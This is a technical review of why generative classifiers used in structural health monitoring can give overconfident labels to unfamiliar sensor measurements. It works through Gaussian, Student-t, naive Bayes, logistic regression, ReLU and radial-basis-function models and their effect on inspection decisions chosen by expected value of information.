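# Overconfident generative classifiers on unfamiliar inputs and the risk to inspection and maintenance decisions

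## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and inspection decisions

Structural health monitoring is the practice of inferring the condition of a bridge, an aircraft or a wind turbine from sensor data, to help its operators decide when to inspect it, repair it or take it out of service. Much of this inference is done with classifiers, statistical models that take a measurement and give a probability to each of several possible conditions. Classifiers learn from examples with known answers. Such examples are scarce in this field, so a structure will eventually produce measurements unlike any in the training data. Hughes, Bull, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, argued that generative classifiers, a common family, can label such measurements with far too much confidence, and that operators who act on the labels may miss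 inspections or shut down sound structures.

### From a sensor to a decision

On a road bridge, for example, accelerometers on the deck can measure the slight vibration caused by traffic and wind. Software then uses these measurements to estimate the bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates when no outside force drives it. These frequencies depend on stiffness and mass. A crack reduces stiffness and so lowers some of them, often by very little. Engineers call such numbers features, and a few can be enough. The real bridge data in the 2022 paper consist of four natural frequencies per measurement.

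The classifier turns the features into probabilities of health states, say 0.90 for undamaged, 0.08 for minor damage and 0.02 for serious damage. An engineer, or a program acting for one, then does nothing, sends an inspector or orders a repair. In the decision theory that this research uses, each pairing of an action with a health state has a utility, which is roughly a sum of money, such as the price of a repair or the loss from a collapse. An action's expected utility is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the health states, and the engineer chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An error in the probabilities changes the expected utilities and can therefore change which action the engineer chooses.

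Structural health monitoring has advantages over inspections at fixed intervals. Hughes (2022), in his doctoral thesis *On Risk-Based Decision-Making for Structural Health Monitoring*, points out that these inspections are sometimes unnecessary and can still miss an imminent failure, because many kinds of damage progress slowly and then quickly. Monitoring helps most where structures are hard to visit, as with offshore wind farms.

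Kamariotis, Chatzi, Hughes and colleagues (2024) write in a position paper, *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems*, that operators have not broadly deployed monitoring on real structures. Codes typically require a bridge inspection every two or three years regardless of sensor data, and owners find it hard to depart from such rules. A classifier that wrongly reports that a bridge is healthy therefore cannot cancel a required inspection, but it can affect what happens between inspections. Such an error matters more where operators already base decisions partly on measured performance, as they do with wind turbines.

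### Why labels are scarce

To train a classifier in the ordinary way, engineers need measurements, each labelled with the structure's true health state at the time. Most structures are undamaged most of the time, so there are many "undamaged" labels and very few of any other kind. Hughes notes in his thesis that getting a comprehensive set of labels would need an expensive test programme that deliberately damaged the asset.

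The number of possible states makes this worse. One of the thesis's case studies is a small laboratory truss with eight cross-members, each either intact or failed, which gives 2⁸ = 256 states of the whole structure. Temperature, load and traffic also alter the measurements, and Bull, Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021) observe in *Probabilistic inference for structural health monitoring* that data for each operational, environmental and damage state are rarely available in advance. Makers of standardised machines may have records of earlier units that ran to failure, but Kamariotis and colleagues note that bridges and similar structures generally lack such records because their designs are more individual.

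Once a monitoring system is running, each new label requires an inspection, in which an engineer checks the state on site and reports it. This requirement affects nearly everything about how the classifiers learn.

### Two ways to build a classifier

Write x for the features and y for the health state. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of the features within each state, along with p(y), how common each state is. It then gets the class probabilities from Bayes' rule:

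p(y = k | x) = p(x | y = k) p(y = k) / p(x), where p(x) = Σⱼ p(x | y = j) p(y = j).

The standard example in structural monitoring is the Gaussian mixture classifier, which has one bell-shaped distribution per health state. The classifier assigns a high probability to "undamaged" when the distribution for that state is much higher than the others at the measured frequencies.

A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly, without modelling how the measurements x are distributed. Logistic regression, a familiar example, fits a boundary between the classes, and the probability rises from 0 to 1 across it. The most important discriminative classifier in the 2022 comparison is the relevance vector machine, which builds its probabilities from functions centred on a small number of training points.

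Engineers had good reasons to start with generative classifiers. With a suitable prior (the assumptions about each bell's centre and spread before any data arrive), a Gaussian model can be updated after each new label by an exact formula, without lengthy optimisation. The classifier can start with very few labels, or with the prior alone. It can also learn from unlabelled measurements, which a monitored bridge produces in large numbers. These measurements show where the data lie, which helps directly in fitting a model of p(x|y) but doesn't help in fitting a model of p(y|x) alone without further assumptions.

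*The philosophical foundations of digital twinning* (2025) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation of a system, with information flowing in both directions between the two. A generative model suits this role because it can simulate the measurements that a given state would produce, and Hughes and colleagues count this suitability as an advantage. In *On generative models as the basis for digital twins*, Tsialiamanis, Wagg, Dervilis and colleagues (2021) propose generative models as the foundation of such twins, arguing that deterministic models cannot account for the uncertainty in most structural modelling.

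The word "generative" can refer to different kinds of model here. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a growing use of generative models in digital twins, but the term there covers diffusion models, generative adversarial networks and similar systems that produce possible responses of a structure. These differ from classifiers that apply Bayes' rule to a few health states, so their popularity is not evidence for or against such classifiers.

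### What a class probability leaves out

An outlying input, which machine-learning papers call out-of-distribution, lies far from the training data or differs from them in kind. Many things can produce one on a bridge, such as an unanticipated form of damage, the first hard frost after installation or a loose sensor. A successful repair may also produce one, because a repaired structure can behave quite differently from the original even when both are undamaged, as Hughes notes in his thesis. Outlying inputs are common in the first months of monitoring, when the training data cover only a few conditions.

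What an engineer would like to learn about such an input depends on quantities that people often run together under the name "uncertainty".

The class probability, p(y|x), measures how likely each listed health state is relative to the others. Its largest value is the classifier's confidence. The probabilities of the listed states must add up to 1, even if the true state is missing from the list.

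The input density, p(x), measures how probable a measurement is under a generative model, whatever its class. A very low value means the measurement fits none of the states well.

Lack of data causes another kind of uncertainty. Suppose the bell curve for "damaged" is fitted to five labelled measurements. Another five from the same damaged bridge might have given a curve with a different centre and twice the width, and a class probability for today's measurement of 0.6 instead of 0.95. More labels would reduce this variation, but they would not help with a measurement on which two well-understood states overlap, because the class probability there stays near 0.5 however many labels the engineer collects. A Bayesian classifier averages over the possible curves, so its class probability includes some of the uncertainty from lack of data. How much it includes far from the data depends on the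 model.

Bayes' rule keeps the first quantity and discards the second. Multiply every p(x | y = j) by the same factor c, however small, and c cancels:

c p(x | y = k) p(y = k) / Σⱼ c p(x | y = j) p(y = j) = p(y = k | x).

In an invented example, the states "undamaged" and "damaged" are equally common. At an everyday measurement, the "undamaged" density is 0.2 and the "damaged" density is 0.002, so the class probability of "undamaged" is 0.2 / 0.202, or about 0.99. At a bizarre measurement, the two densities are 2 × 10⁻³¹ and 2 × 10⁻³³. The engineer still receives a class probability of about 0.99, although the input density is thirty orders of magnitude lower.

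The cancellation of the input density p(x) shows that a generative classifier can give an unfamiliar input a confident label, but it does not prove that generative classifiers are worse than discriminative ones. A discriminative classifier never models p(x), and its class probabilities also add up to 1, so they don't separately measure how unfamiliar an input is either. If anything, the generative classifier has an advantage, because it computes p(x) along the way and an engineer could look at it. Whether it usually gives unfamiliar inputs confident labels depends on how the ratio between the class densities behaves far from the data. Whether a discriminative classifier does better depends on the shape of its own functions in the same region.

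### Active learning and the value of an inspection

Each label requires an inspection, so it helps to choose which measurements to have labelled. In active learning, the algorithm makes that choice during training. Bull, Rogers, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic active learning*, developed a version for structural monitoring. They wrote that the lack of labels had forced the field to depend on outlier analysis, which can flag an unusual measurement but cannot identify the damage behind it. Their algorithm requests labels for measurements that the classifier cannot clearly assign to one state, and for those with a low density under the current model, so an unusual measurement prompts an inspection.

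Hughes and his co-authors later put a different rule in its place. Some strange measurements make no difference to any decision, and an inspection of them is money wasted; *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) makes the same criticism of selecting measurements by their likelihood. The replacement, risk-based active learning, orders an inspection only when it is worth its price. The measure of worth is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

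EVPI = (best expected utility if the engineer learns the state before acting) − (best expected utility now).

With U(d, k) for the utility of action d when the structure is in state k, this becomes

EVPI = Σₖ p(y = k | x) maxᵈ U(d, k) − maxᵈ Σₖ p(y = k | x) U(d, k).

In the first term, the engineer learns the state and then picks the best action for it, while in the second, the engineer must pick one action for all the states. The difference is the most that a rational owner would pay to learn the state. "Perfect" means that the inspector always reports the true state. A real inspection is fallible, so it is worth at most the EVPI.

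During monitoring, the classifier gives class probabilities for each new measurement, and the program compares the EVPI with the cost of an inspection. If the EVPI is higher, an engineer inspects the structure, and the classifier updates using the findings as a new label. If it is lower, the owner acts on the class probabilities without an inspection. Hughes reports in his thesis that the scheme improved decisions cost-effectively and reduced the number of inspections.

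The loop can fail to correct an overconfident classifier because the EVPI depends on class probabilities and utilities but not on p(x), the density of the measurement. If the classifier gives one health state a probability of 1, the two terms in the formula are equal and the EVPI is zero, however unusual the measurement. No inspection follows, so the classifier receives no new label that could correct it. Under the 2019 rule, the low density could still have triggered an inspection. Risk-based learning also needs a list of health states before it starts, because the utilities refer to them, whereas the earlier method could add a class when the data required one.

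Selective labelling also causes sampling bias. Labels concentrate where inspections look valuable, so the labelled data stop resembling the real mix of conditions. Hughes and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper largely to address this problem, and the argument about overconfidence came from that work.

### The claim and the evidence that bears on it

Hughes and colleagues claim that generative classifiers can be over-confident on outlying data, which may cause unwarranted downtime or missed inspections in operation. They say that discriminative classifiers are less certain about such data, and that this lower confidence triggers an inspection.

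The argument depends on several claims all being true, and they need different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can establish how a given model behaves far from its training data, but only for that model. Decision analysis can show when a wrong probability changes an action, which it often does not. For example, an owner who would leave the bridge open at a probability of either 0.90 or 0.99 is unaffected by the exaggeration. The direct comparison of the two kinds of classifier rests on simulated data and measurements from one bridge. Benchmark experiments on images, text and patient records use far more data and very different models, and they help show how widely the pattern holds. Tests of safeguards are relevant because an engineer who can detect outlying inputs by other means may not need to change classifier. Field records of missed faults and false alarms are the most direct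 evidence of harm, provided they identify the type of classifier and the cause of the error.

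## Mathematical analysis: what a generative classifier says far from its data

The input density cancels in Bayes' rule, so a generative classifier's label for an unfamiliar measurement depends only on how the class densities compare at that point. Far from the data, all of these densities are tiny, but some fall much faster than others, and the class whose density falls most slowly usually receives nearly all of the probability. For Gaussian models, a few lines of algebra show which class this is, and the answer depends on modelling details that seem to have little to do with outlying inputs.

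The algebra is simplest in log-odds. For two classes,

L(x) = ln[p(y = 1 | x) / p(y = 2 | x)] = ln[p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 2)] + ln[p(y = 1) / p(y = 2)].

Log-odds L of 0 correspond to a class probability of 0.5, 3 to about 0.95, and 10 to 0.99995. The last term of L comes from the class proportions and is the same for every x. We move far from the data along a fixed direction u by setting x = ru and increasing the distance r. If L then tends to +∞ or −∞, confidence tends to 1.

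The numbers here come from an invented monitoring problem with a single feature. "Undamaged" measurements are centred at 0 and "damaged" ones at 3, and both have a spread of 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Gaussians with a shared covariance

A Gaussian distribution has a mean μ, which is its centre, and a covariance matrix C, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose that both classes have the same C. Each log-density then contains the term −½xᵀC⁻¹x, and the two copies cancel in the subtraction. The log-odds that remain are linear in x:

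L(x) = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ C⁻¹ [x − ½(μ₁ + μ₂)] + ln[p(y = 1) / p(y = 2)].

Each further step in direction u therefore adds the same amount to L, so confidence tends to 1 unless u is exactly parallel to the boundary between the classes, in which case L stays constant.

In the example with equal class proportions, the log-odds for "damaged" are 3x − 4.5. At x = 3, the centre of the damaged cluster, they are 4.5, which gives a class probability of 98.9%. At x = 10, seven standard deviations from that centre, they are 25.5, or odds of more than 100 billion to one. The classifier is therefore far more confident about a measurement far from its data than about one typical of damage.

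The label may still be right. If worsening damage raises the feature, x = 10 could come from a badly damaged bridge, and linear extrapolation gives the correct label. But the classifier would assign the same label with the same confidence if a loose sensor happened to read 10.

### Gaussians with different covariances

Most structural monitoring work lets each health state have its own covariance, because an undamaged bridge observed through a whole year will vary more than a damaged one observed for a week. The squared terms then no longer cancel. As Murphy (1981), in *On classical and other methods of discriminant analysis and estimation of log-odds*, writes it out, the log-odds become quadratic:

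L(x) = −½(x − μ₁)ᵀC₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₂)ᵀC₂⁻¹(x − μ₂) − ½ ln(|C₁| / |C₂|) + ln[p(y = 1) / p(y = 2)].

Far out along u, the squared terms dominate everything else:

L(ru) ≈ ½r² (uᵀC₂⁻¹u − uᵀC₁⁻¹u).

The quantity uᵀC⁻¹u is one over the variance of a class along that line, given no movement off the line. Far along the line, the classifier therefore picks the class for which this variance is larger, wherever the two centres are. Its confidence also approaches 1 faster than with a shared covariance, because L now grows with the square of the distance.

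If the undamaged state in the example has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, and the damaged state is unchanged, the classifier assigns the label "damaged" between about x = 1.6 and x = 9.2 and "undamaged" outside that interval. The class probability of "undamaged" is 87% at x = 10 and 99.97% at x = 12. This moderate change in one estimated width reverses the label at both points, where the odds in favor of "damaged" were previously more than 100 billion to one.

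This behaviour can be useful. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, model the density of ordinary inputs with one set of Gaussians and the density of everything else with another, and they make every Gaussian in the second set wider than every Gaussian in the first. Far enough from the training data, the second set therefore always gives the higher density. Their model assigns equal probability to each of its M classes when an input belongs to "everything else", so they can prove that every class probability tends to 1/M far from the data, and they give an explicit distance beyond which it is within any chosen tolerance of 1/M. They fit the wide Gaussians to a large collection of miscellaneous images. A bridge owner has no obvious equivalent of that collection, and the Gaussian mixture classifier in structural monitoring has no class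 for "everything else", so it assigns inputs far from its data to whichever listed health state happens to have the largest spread.

### Averaging over uncertain parameters

The analysis so far treats the means and covariances as known, but in practice they are estimates, sometimes from only three or four labels. The plug-in approach puts these estimates into the Gaussian formula as though they were exact. The Bayesian approach, which Hughes and colleagues use, averages over all the means and covariances that are plausible given the labels.

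Their prior for each class, a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, has four settings. A centre m₀ has a strength κ₀, and a matrix S₀, which sets the expected covariance, has a strength v₀. The strengths act much like a number of imaginary labels. After nₖ real labels of class k, κ₀ becomes κ₀ + nₖ and v₀ becomes v₀ + nₖ. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty turns the class's Gaussian into a Student-t predictive distribution, with

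ν = v₀ + nₖ − D + 1

degrees of freedom, where D is the number of features. Its density is proportional to

(1 + d²/ν)^(−(ν + D)/2),

where d is the distance from the class's centre in units of its scale. A Gaussian density falls like exp(−d²/2). The Student-t density falls only like a power of the distance, and with few labels it is a low power.

Far out, the density of class k falls like r^(−(ν + D)). Substituting for ν gives r^(−(v₀ + nₖ + 1)), from which the number of features has dropped out. Dividing one class by another removes v₀ as well, provided that every class has the same prior strength:

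p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 2) ≈ constant × r^(n₂ − n₁).

If class 1 has fewer labels, the exponent is positive and the ratio grows without limit. So the class with the fewest labels is the most probable far from the data, in every direction. The class centres and estimated spreads can't change this, because they affect only the constant factor. The same is true of the class proportions, which Hughes and colleagues estimate as (nₖ + αₖ)/(n + α₀), where n is the total number of labels, αₖ is a prior count for class k and α₀ is the sum of the prior counts.

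Hughes and colleagues write that the classifier will make overconfident predictions on outlying data in favour of under-represented classes, because those classes have the heaviest tails. The formula also gives the strength of the effect. If one class has one label fewer than the other, doubling the distance eventually only doubles the odds in its favour. With 36 fewer, it eventually multiplies the odds by 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

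### The same measurement, two confident answers

Suppose the engineers in the example have 3 labels for "undamaged" and 39 for "damaged". With v₀ = 1 and one feature, the degrees of freedom are 4 and 40. With a prior count of 1 for each class, the class proportions are 4/44 and 40/44. Both Student-t distributions have a scale of 1.

At x = 10, the undamaged density is 0.375 × (1 + 100/4)^(−2.5), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The damaged density is 0.396 × (1 + 49/40)^(−20.5), or about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. The damaged class is ten times as common as the undamaged class, which reduces the odds for "undamaged" from about 3,600 to 1 to about 360 to 1. The classifier therefore reports "undamaged" with a probability of 99.7%, even though the measurement is ten units from the undamaged centre and seven from the damaged one.

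| Measurement x | Student-t classifier (3 and 39 labels) | Gaussian classifier (shared spread, equal proportions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undamaged, 86% | undamaged, 98.9% |
| 5 | damaged, 99.5% | damaged, 99.997% |
| 8 | undamaged, 63% | damaged, over 99.9999% |
| 10 | undamaged, 99.7% | damaged, over 99.9999% |
| 20 | undamaged, over 99.9999% | damaged, over 99.9999% |

The two classifiers give opposite results at x = 10 because their distributions have different tails, not because of the unequal class proportions. Giving the Gaussian classifier the same proportions, 4/44 and 40/44, would multiply its odds of "damaged" by ten. An owner who used only one of the models would see a class probability close to 1 and no sign that the other, fitted to the same bridge, gave the opposite result. The Student-t classifier's input density at x = 10 is about 36,000 times lower than at x = 3, so a check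 on input density could flag the measurement.

The Student-t classifier's 99.7% probability for the undamaged state at x = 10 would be the correct Bayesian answer if the states were Gaussian, the prior were right and every measurement had to come from one of the two states. The undamaged state has only three labels, so its spread is very uncertain and could be wide enough to reach x = 10. The damaged state's distribution is well estimated from thirty-nine labels, which makes a measurement seven units from its centre almost impossible. The problem is the assumption that there are only two states, which fails if the bridge has a new kind of damage or a sensor is faulty. The measurement is unlikely under the undamaged state and even less likely under the damaged one, but normalising over only these two gives near-certainty that the bridge is undamaged.

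### Unequal counts matter more than small ones

The algebra suggests that the unequal distribution of the labels makes the Student-t classifier's predictions certain, whereas data scarcity alone makes them less confident. Hughes and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to scarcity more generally.

With equal counts, the exponent n₂ − n₁ is zero and the ratio of densities tends to a constant. If the scales are also equal, that constant is 1 and the class probability moves back towards the class proportions. If each state in the example has 3 labels, the probability of "damaged" is 84% at x = 10 and 69% at x = 20, which is reasonable for inputs this far from the data.

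The drift can be very slow, however. With the original 42 labels split evenly, 21 for each state, the probability of "damaged" is still 99.8% at x = 10 and 97% at x = 20, and it does not fall to 67% until about x = 100. Over any range a working sensor might cover, this classifier behaves much like the plain Gaussian one.

Even with equal label counts, a difference in width between the classes can make the classifier overconfident far from its data. With one feature, the odds in favour of the wider class tend to (s₁/s₂)^ν, where s₁ and s₂ are the scales of the wider and narrower classes. If one class is 1.5 times as wide as the other, the limiting odds are about 5 to 1 with 3 labels each and about 7,500 to 1 with 21 labels each. Certainty is therefore not inevitable when the counts are equal, but it can easily occur, and it becomes more likely as labels accumulate.

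The direction of the errors depends on which state has the fewest labels. If the counts in the example are swapped, so that "undamaged" has 39 labels and "damaged" has 3, the classifier labels x = 10 as damaged with odds of about 21 million to one. It also labels x = −10 as damaged, at about a million to one, even though that measurement is on the opposite side of the undamaged cluster from all known damage. Ordinary monitoring produces counts like these, so the likely error there is a false alarm.

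Selective labelling can reverse the imbalance. In the simulated example of Hughes and colleagues, four health states occur about equally often, so each receives roughly 25% of the labels when they are requested at random. When the algorithm uses the EVPI to choose which labels to request, significant damage accounts for more than half of all labels within 50 requests and peaks at around 80%. This happens because inspections are most valuable near the boundary between significant and critical damage, so the algorithm requests most of them there. The other states, including the undamaged one, share the remaining labels. Hughes and colleagues warn that if benign classes have too few labels, the classifier could overlook extreme damage.

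The same shortage of labels has the opposite effect close to the data. The tutorial *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) includes a demonstration with plug-in Gaussians in which three classes have 200, 100 and 10 samples. The class with 10 is assigned only a small part of the space because its estimated proportion is small. Both effects are present in the 3-and-39 example. The classifier predicts "damaged" from about x = 0.7, well before the midpoint of 1.5, to about x = 7.8, and "undamaged" beyond that.

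### What else goes wrong with few labels

Estimating an invertible covariance matrix for D features requires more than D labelled points. Estimating the mean uses up one of them, so the nₖ labelled points in class k vary in at most nₖ − 1 directions. The bridge data has four natural frequencies, so each state needs at least five labelled points. With fewer, the estimated matrix is singular, so it has no inverse to put into the Gaussian formula. University of Oxford lecture notes give this as a standard limitation of plug-in classifiers, and Srivastava, Gupta and Frigyik (2007), in *Bayesian Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, treat the ill-posed estimation of Gaussian parameters as a reason to use a Bayesian approach.

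With barely enough labels to pass the threshold, the estimate still makes a class look much too narrow in some directions, so the log-odds there grow much too fast. Murphy calculated the average exaggeration for two classes with a shared covariance estimated from n labels each. With D features, plug-in log-odds overstate the true ones by a fraction (D + 1)/(2n − D − 3). For four features that is 167% with 5 labels per class, 38% with 10 and under 3% with 100. An exaggeration of 38% would turn log-odds of 3 into about 4.2, or a class probability of 95% into 98%.

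The Bayesian version always has an invertible covariance because the prior's matrix S₀ fills in the missing directions, but the estimate in those directions then comes from the prior. Hughes and colleagues start every class as a Gaussian with zero mean and unit variance, and report that their initial model fits poorly because this prior outweighs the few labels. With κ₀ = 1, three labelled points with a mean of 3 give an estimated centre of 2.25, a quarter of the way back to zero.

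Far from the data, the prior can determine the label. Its strength v₀ cancels from the limiting exponent but still affects how far out the limit applies. In the running example, raising v₀ from 1 to 11 with the same labels, centres and scales changes the degrees of freedom to 14 and 50. The class probability at x = 10 then moves from 99.7% "undamaged" to 65% "damaged". Few engineers would have a firm view on whether to give their prior guess about a covariance the weight of one label or eleven.

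A single class probability doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *Uncertainty in Discriminant Analysis* (Hirst, 1988) gives an example from the diagnosis of Conn's syndrome, a form of high blood pressure with two types that need different treatment. Doctors had measured eight variables on 20 patients with one type, 11 with the other and 4 without a diagnosis. Eleven patients were too few to estimate a covariance for eight variables, so Hirst used only four. For one undiagnosed patient, the estimated probability of type 1 was 0.18, which looks like a fairly clear case of type 2. But an approximate 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91, so a decision rule that used only the 0.18 would have acted on almost no evidence.

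### Older comparisons of plug-in and predictive methods

Statisticians argued about these two approaches long before anyone applied them to bridges. According to Hirst, Seymour Geisser's 1964 work led several authors to recommend the Bayesian version, which they called "predictive". Among them, Aitchison, Habbema and Kay noted in *A Critical Comparison of Two Methods of Statistical Discrimination* (1977) that commonly recommended methods could give clinically different assessments, and used simulations to support the ones that theory suggested were more realistic. Others replied that the plug-in method did about as well once they had corrected its average bias.

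In Murphy's results, when the classes share a covariance, the predictive method has smaller errors overall and tends to understate the log-odds, which is safer than overstating them. When the covariances differ but are proportional to each other, the bias-corrected plug-in method does better. The Gaussian mixture classifiers that engineers use in structural monitoring give each state its own covariance, so the case for the predictive method is weaker there.

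Murphy also found the predictive method sensitive to unequal sample sizes, and the fewest-labels effect appears in his formulas for a simpler setting, where the shared covariance C is known exactly and only the means are uncertain. The predictive distribution for a class with n labels is then a Gaussian with covariance (1 + 1/n)C. For 8 and 40 labels, the sample sizes in one of his comparisons, the factors are 1.125 and 1.025. The distribution for the class with 8 labels is slightly wider, so that class gets the higher probability far from the data, by the rule for different covariances. Uncertainty about the means is therefore enough to produce the effect, without heavy tails or a particular prior for the covariance.

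If the classes share an unknown covariance and the engineer estimates it from all the labels, both Student-t distributions have the same degrees of freedom. With equal sample sizes, Murphy's formula then gives log-odds that tend to zero far from the data, whereas the plug-in version of the same model tends to certainty. With 3 and 39 labels and one feature, the corresponding calculation gives limiting odds of 19 to 1 for "undamaged" after allowing for class proportions, or a probability of 95%. That is too confident for an arbitrary distant measurement, but it is a ceiling, whereas with separate covariances the probability can approach certainty. Pooling the covariance would be an easy partial remedy if damage left the spread of the measurements unchanged, but that is a strong assumption.

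None of these comparisons tested outlying inputs. Murphy averaged errors over measurements that came from the two populations in the model. Hirst cites an argument that the choice of method matters little, because the methods differ by order 1/n while the uncertainty in either estimate is of order 1/√n. That argument holds x fixed while the number of labels grows, so it doesn't cover the running example at x = 10, where the number of labels is fixed, x is far from the data, and the two methods give opposite answers.

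### Naive Bayes and repeated evidence

A naive Bayes classifier avoids estimating a full covariance matrix by assuming that the features are independent within each class:

p(x | y = k) = p(x₁ | y = k) × p(x₂ | y = k) × … × p(x_D | y = k).

A naive Bayes classifier needs far fewer labels than one with a full covariance matrix, because it estimates one spread per feature and ignores how the features vary together. Its log-odds are a sum with one contribution from each feature, so if two features carry the same information, the classifier counts it twice. For example, if one frequency favours "damaged" by 3 to 1, the probability of damage is 75%. If the classifier receives four copies of that frequency, the odds become 3⁴ = 81 to 1, or 98.8%, even though the copies add no new evidence.

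For Gaussian features it is possible to say exactly how much this inflates the log-odds. Let all D features have the same variance, let every pair have correlation ρ, and let damage shift each of them by the same amount. With equal class proportions, naive Bayes then multiplies the correct log-odds by

1 + (D − 1)ρ.

With four features and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 3.7, so correct log-odds of 2 (a probability of 88%) become 7.4 (99.94%). Natural frequencies are likely to have this problem because they all depend on the stiffness of one structure at one temperature.

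The inflation affects ordinary measurements as well as outlying ones. With shared variances, the log-odds are still linear, so the classifier still approaches certainty far from the data, but the slope is 3.7 times too steep and it becomes nearly certain at much smaller distances. Naive Bayes can also be underconfident. If temperature moves two frequencies together and damage lowers only one, the gap between them is the best evidence of damage, but naive Bayes gives it too little weight because it ignores their correlation.

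### How far away real measurements lie

All these limits apply as r grows without bound. A real sensor gives a finite reading, and the algebra doesn't predict where the next one will fall. In the running example, the Gaussian and Student-t classifiers agree on "damaged" from x = 1.5 to about x = 7.8. If a hard frost moves the feature to 6, the fewest-labels result is irrelevant, and the owner has the more ordinary problem that both models call a bridge damaged when it is only cold. If a loose connection moves the feature to 12, the label depends on the tails of the chosen model.

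We also can't use the models to estimate how often this happens. Under the damaged Gaussian, a measurement at x = 10 or beyond has a probability of about one in 800 billion. That figure doesn't apply to measurements caused by frost, new kinds of damage or broken sensors, because they don't come from the damaged Gaussian.

There is some reason to expect large distances when a classifier uses several features. A measurement that is three standard deviations off on each of four independent features is six standard deviations from the centre, although no single reading looks extraordinary. Correlation between features can make the distance larger still. If two frequencies have a correlation of 0.99, a measurement with one frequency one standard deviation high and the other one standard deviation low lies 14 units from the centre, in the units that the Gaussian formula uses. Damage to one part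 of a bridge could plausibly produce such a measurement by lowering one frequency but not the other.

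## Mathematical analysis: what discriminative classifiers say there

Hughes and colleagues found that their discriminative classifiers, two versions of the relevance vector machine, were much less certain about outlying data than their Gaussian mixture classifier. But these models differ in more ways than being discriminative or generative. Modelling p(y|x) directly is not enough to keep confidence low far from the data, since logistic regression and ordinary neural networks also model it directly and still approach certainty there, much as the Gaussian classifiers do. The relevance vector machine behaves differently because of the particular functions in its formula.

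### Logistic regression

For two classes, logistic regression makes the log-odds a linear function of the features:

L(x) = wᵀx + b.

Logistic regression fits the weights w and the intercept b that make the observed labels most probable. Its log-odds are linear in the input, as they are for two Gaussians with a shared covariance, so under both models confidence tends to 1 as the input moves farther away in almost every direction.

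In the running example, with plenty of labels split equally between the classes, logistic regression would give the same log-odds for "damaged" as the Gaussian classifier, 3x − 4.5. Replacing the Gaussian classifier with logistic regression would therefore not reduce the overconfidence at x = 10.

Logistic regression avoids one fault of the Student-t classifier, its tendency to favour the class with the fewest labels. In logistic regression, unequal label counts mainly shift the intercept. With 3 "undamaged" and 39 "damaged" labels, the shift is about ln(39/3) = 2.6 towards "damaged", which cannot reverse the label far from the training data.

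Having few labels causes a different problem. Three "undamaged" measurements and thirty-nine "damaged" ones may well fall on opposite sides of some threshold. The fit then keeps improving as the slope increases, so the best slope is infinite. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights, but then the strength of the penalty largely determines how fast confidence approaches 1.

### ReLU networks

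A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this over several layers. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer gives a score fₖ(x) for each class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into class probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

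In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature and two classes. The graph of the log-odds is made of straight segments, with a bend wherever some unit switches between zero and positive. A network has finitely many units, so the graph has finitely many bends. Beyond the last bend the graph is a straight line, and unless that line is flat, the log-odds go to plus or minus infinity.

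With more features, the units' on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every score is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a ray from the origin cannot re-enter a region it has left and must eventually stay in one. There the scores are fₖ(ru) = r vₖᵀu + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. As r increases, the score of the class with the largest vₖᵀu exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

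The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the common forms of pooling. Its main condition is that no two classes have identical vₖ in a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition, but very small networks can. For example, if a network has a single hidden unit, its scores are constant wherever that unit is off.

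Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't help. Because the scores grow linearly with distance, halving them only doubles the distance at which they reach a given value.

The theorem doesn't give that distance, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They took images of random noise and multiplied every pixel by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, about 8 and 10 for two networks trained on different sets of small colour photographs, and 28 for one trained on house numbers. They repeated the test with networks they had trained to give low confidence on noise. The factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits and to about 45 and 50 for two of the others, but stayed at 9.9 for the second set of photographs.

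Most of the scaled images are no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceed the permitted maximum. The theorem doesn't apply directly to inputs with fixed limits, and natural frequencies have physical limits too. A network's near-certainty would be harmless if it occurred only at frequencies that no bridge could have and no faulty sensor could report. But a factor of 1.5 is small enough that an engineer could not dismiss the result as relevant only to infinitely large inputs.

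### Radial basis functions

In the same work, Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for another discriminative classifier, a network of radial basis functions. Its scores are

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢₖ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the xᵢ are training points. Each term is a bump centred on one training point, with a height wᵢₖ that depends on the class. The constant γ sets how quickly the bumps fall away. Far from every training point all the bumps are close to zero, so all the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

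The theorem also says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)].

For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, confidence is at most 55% at any point more than 2.2 units from all the training data. Making the weights ten times larger increases this distance only to 2.6 units, because the distance depends on the logarithm of A. No comparable guarantee is possible for an ordinary ReLU network.

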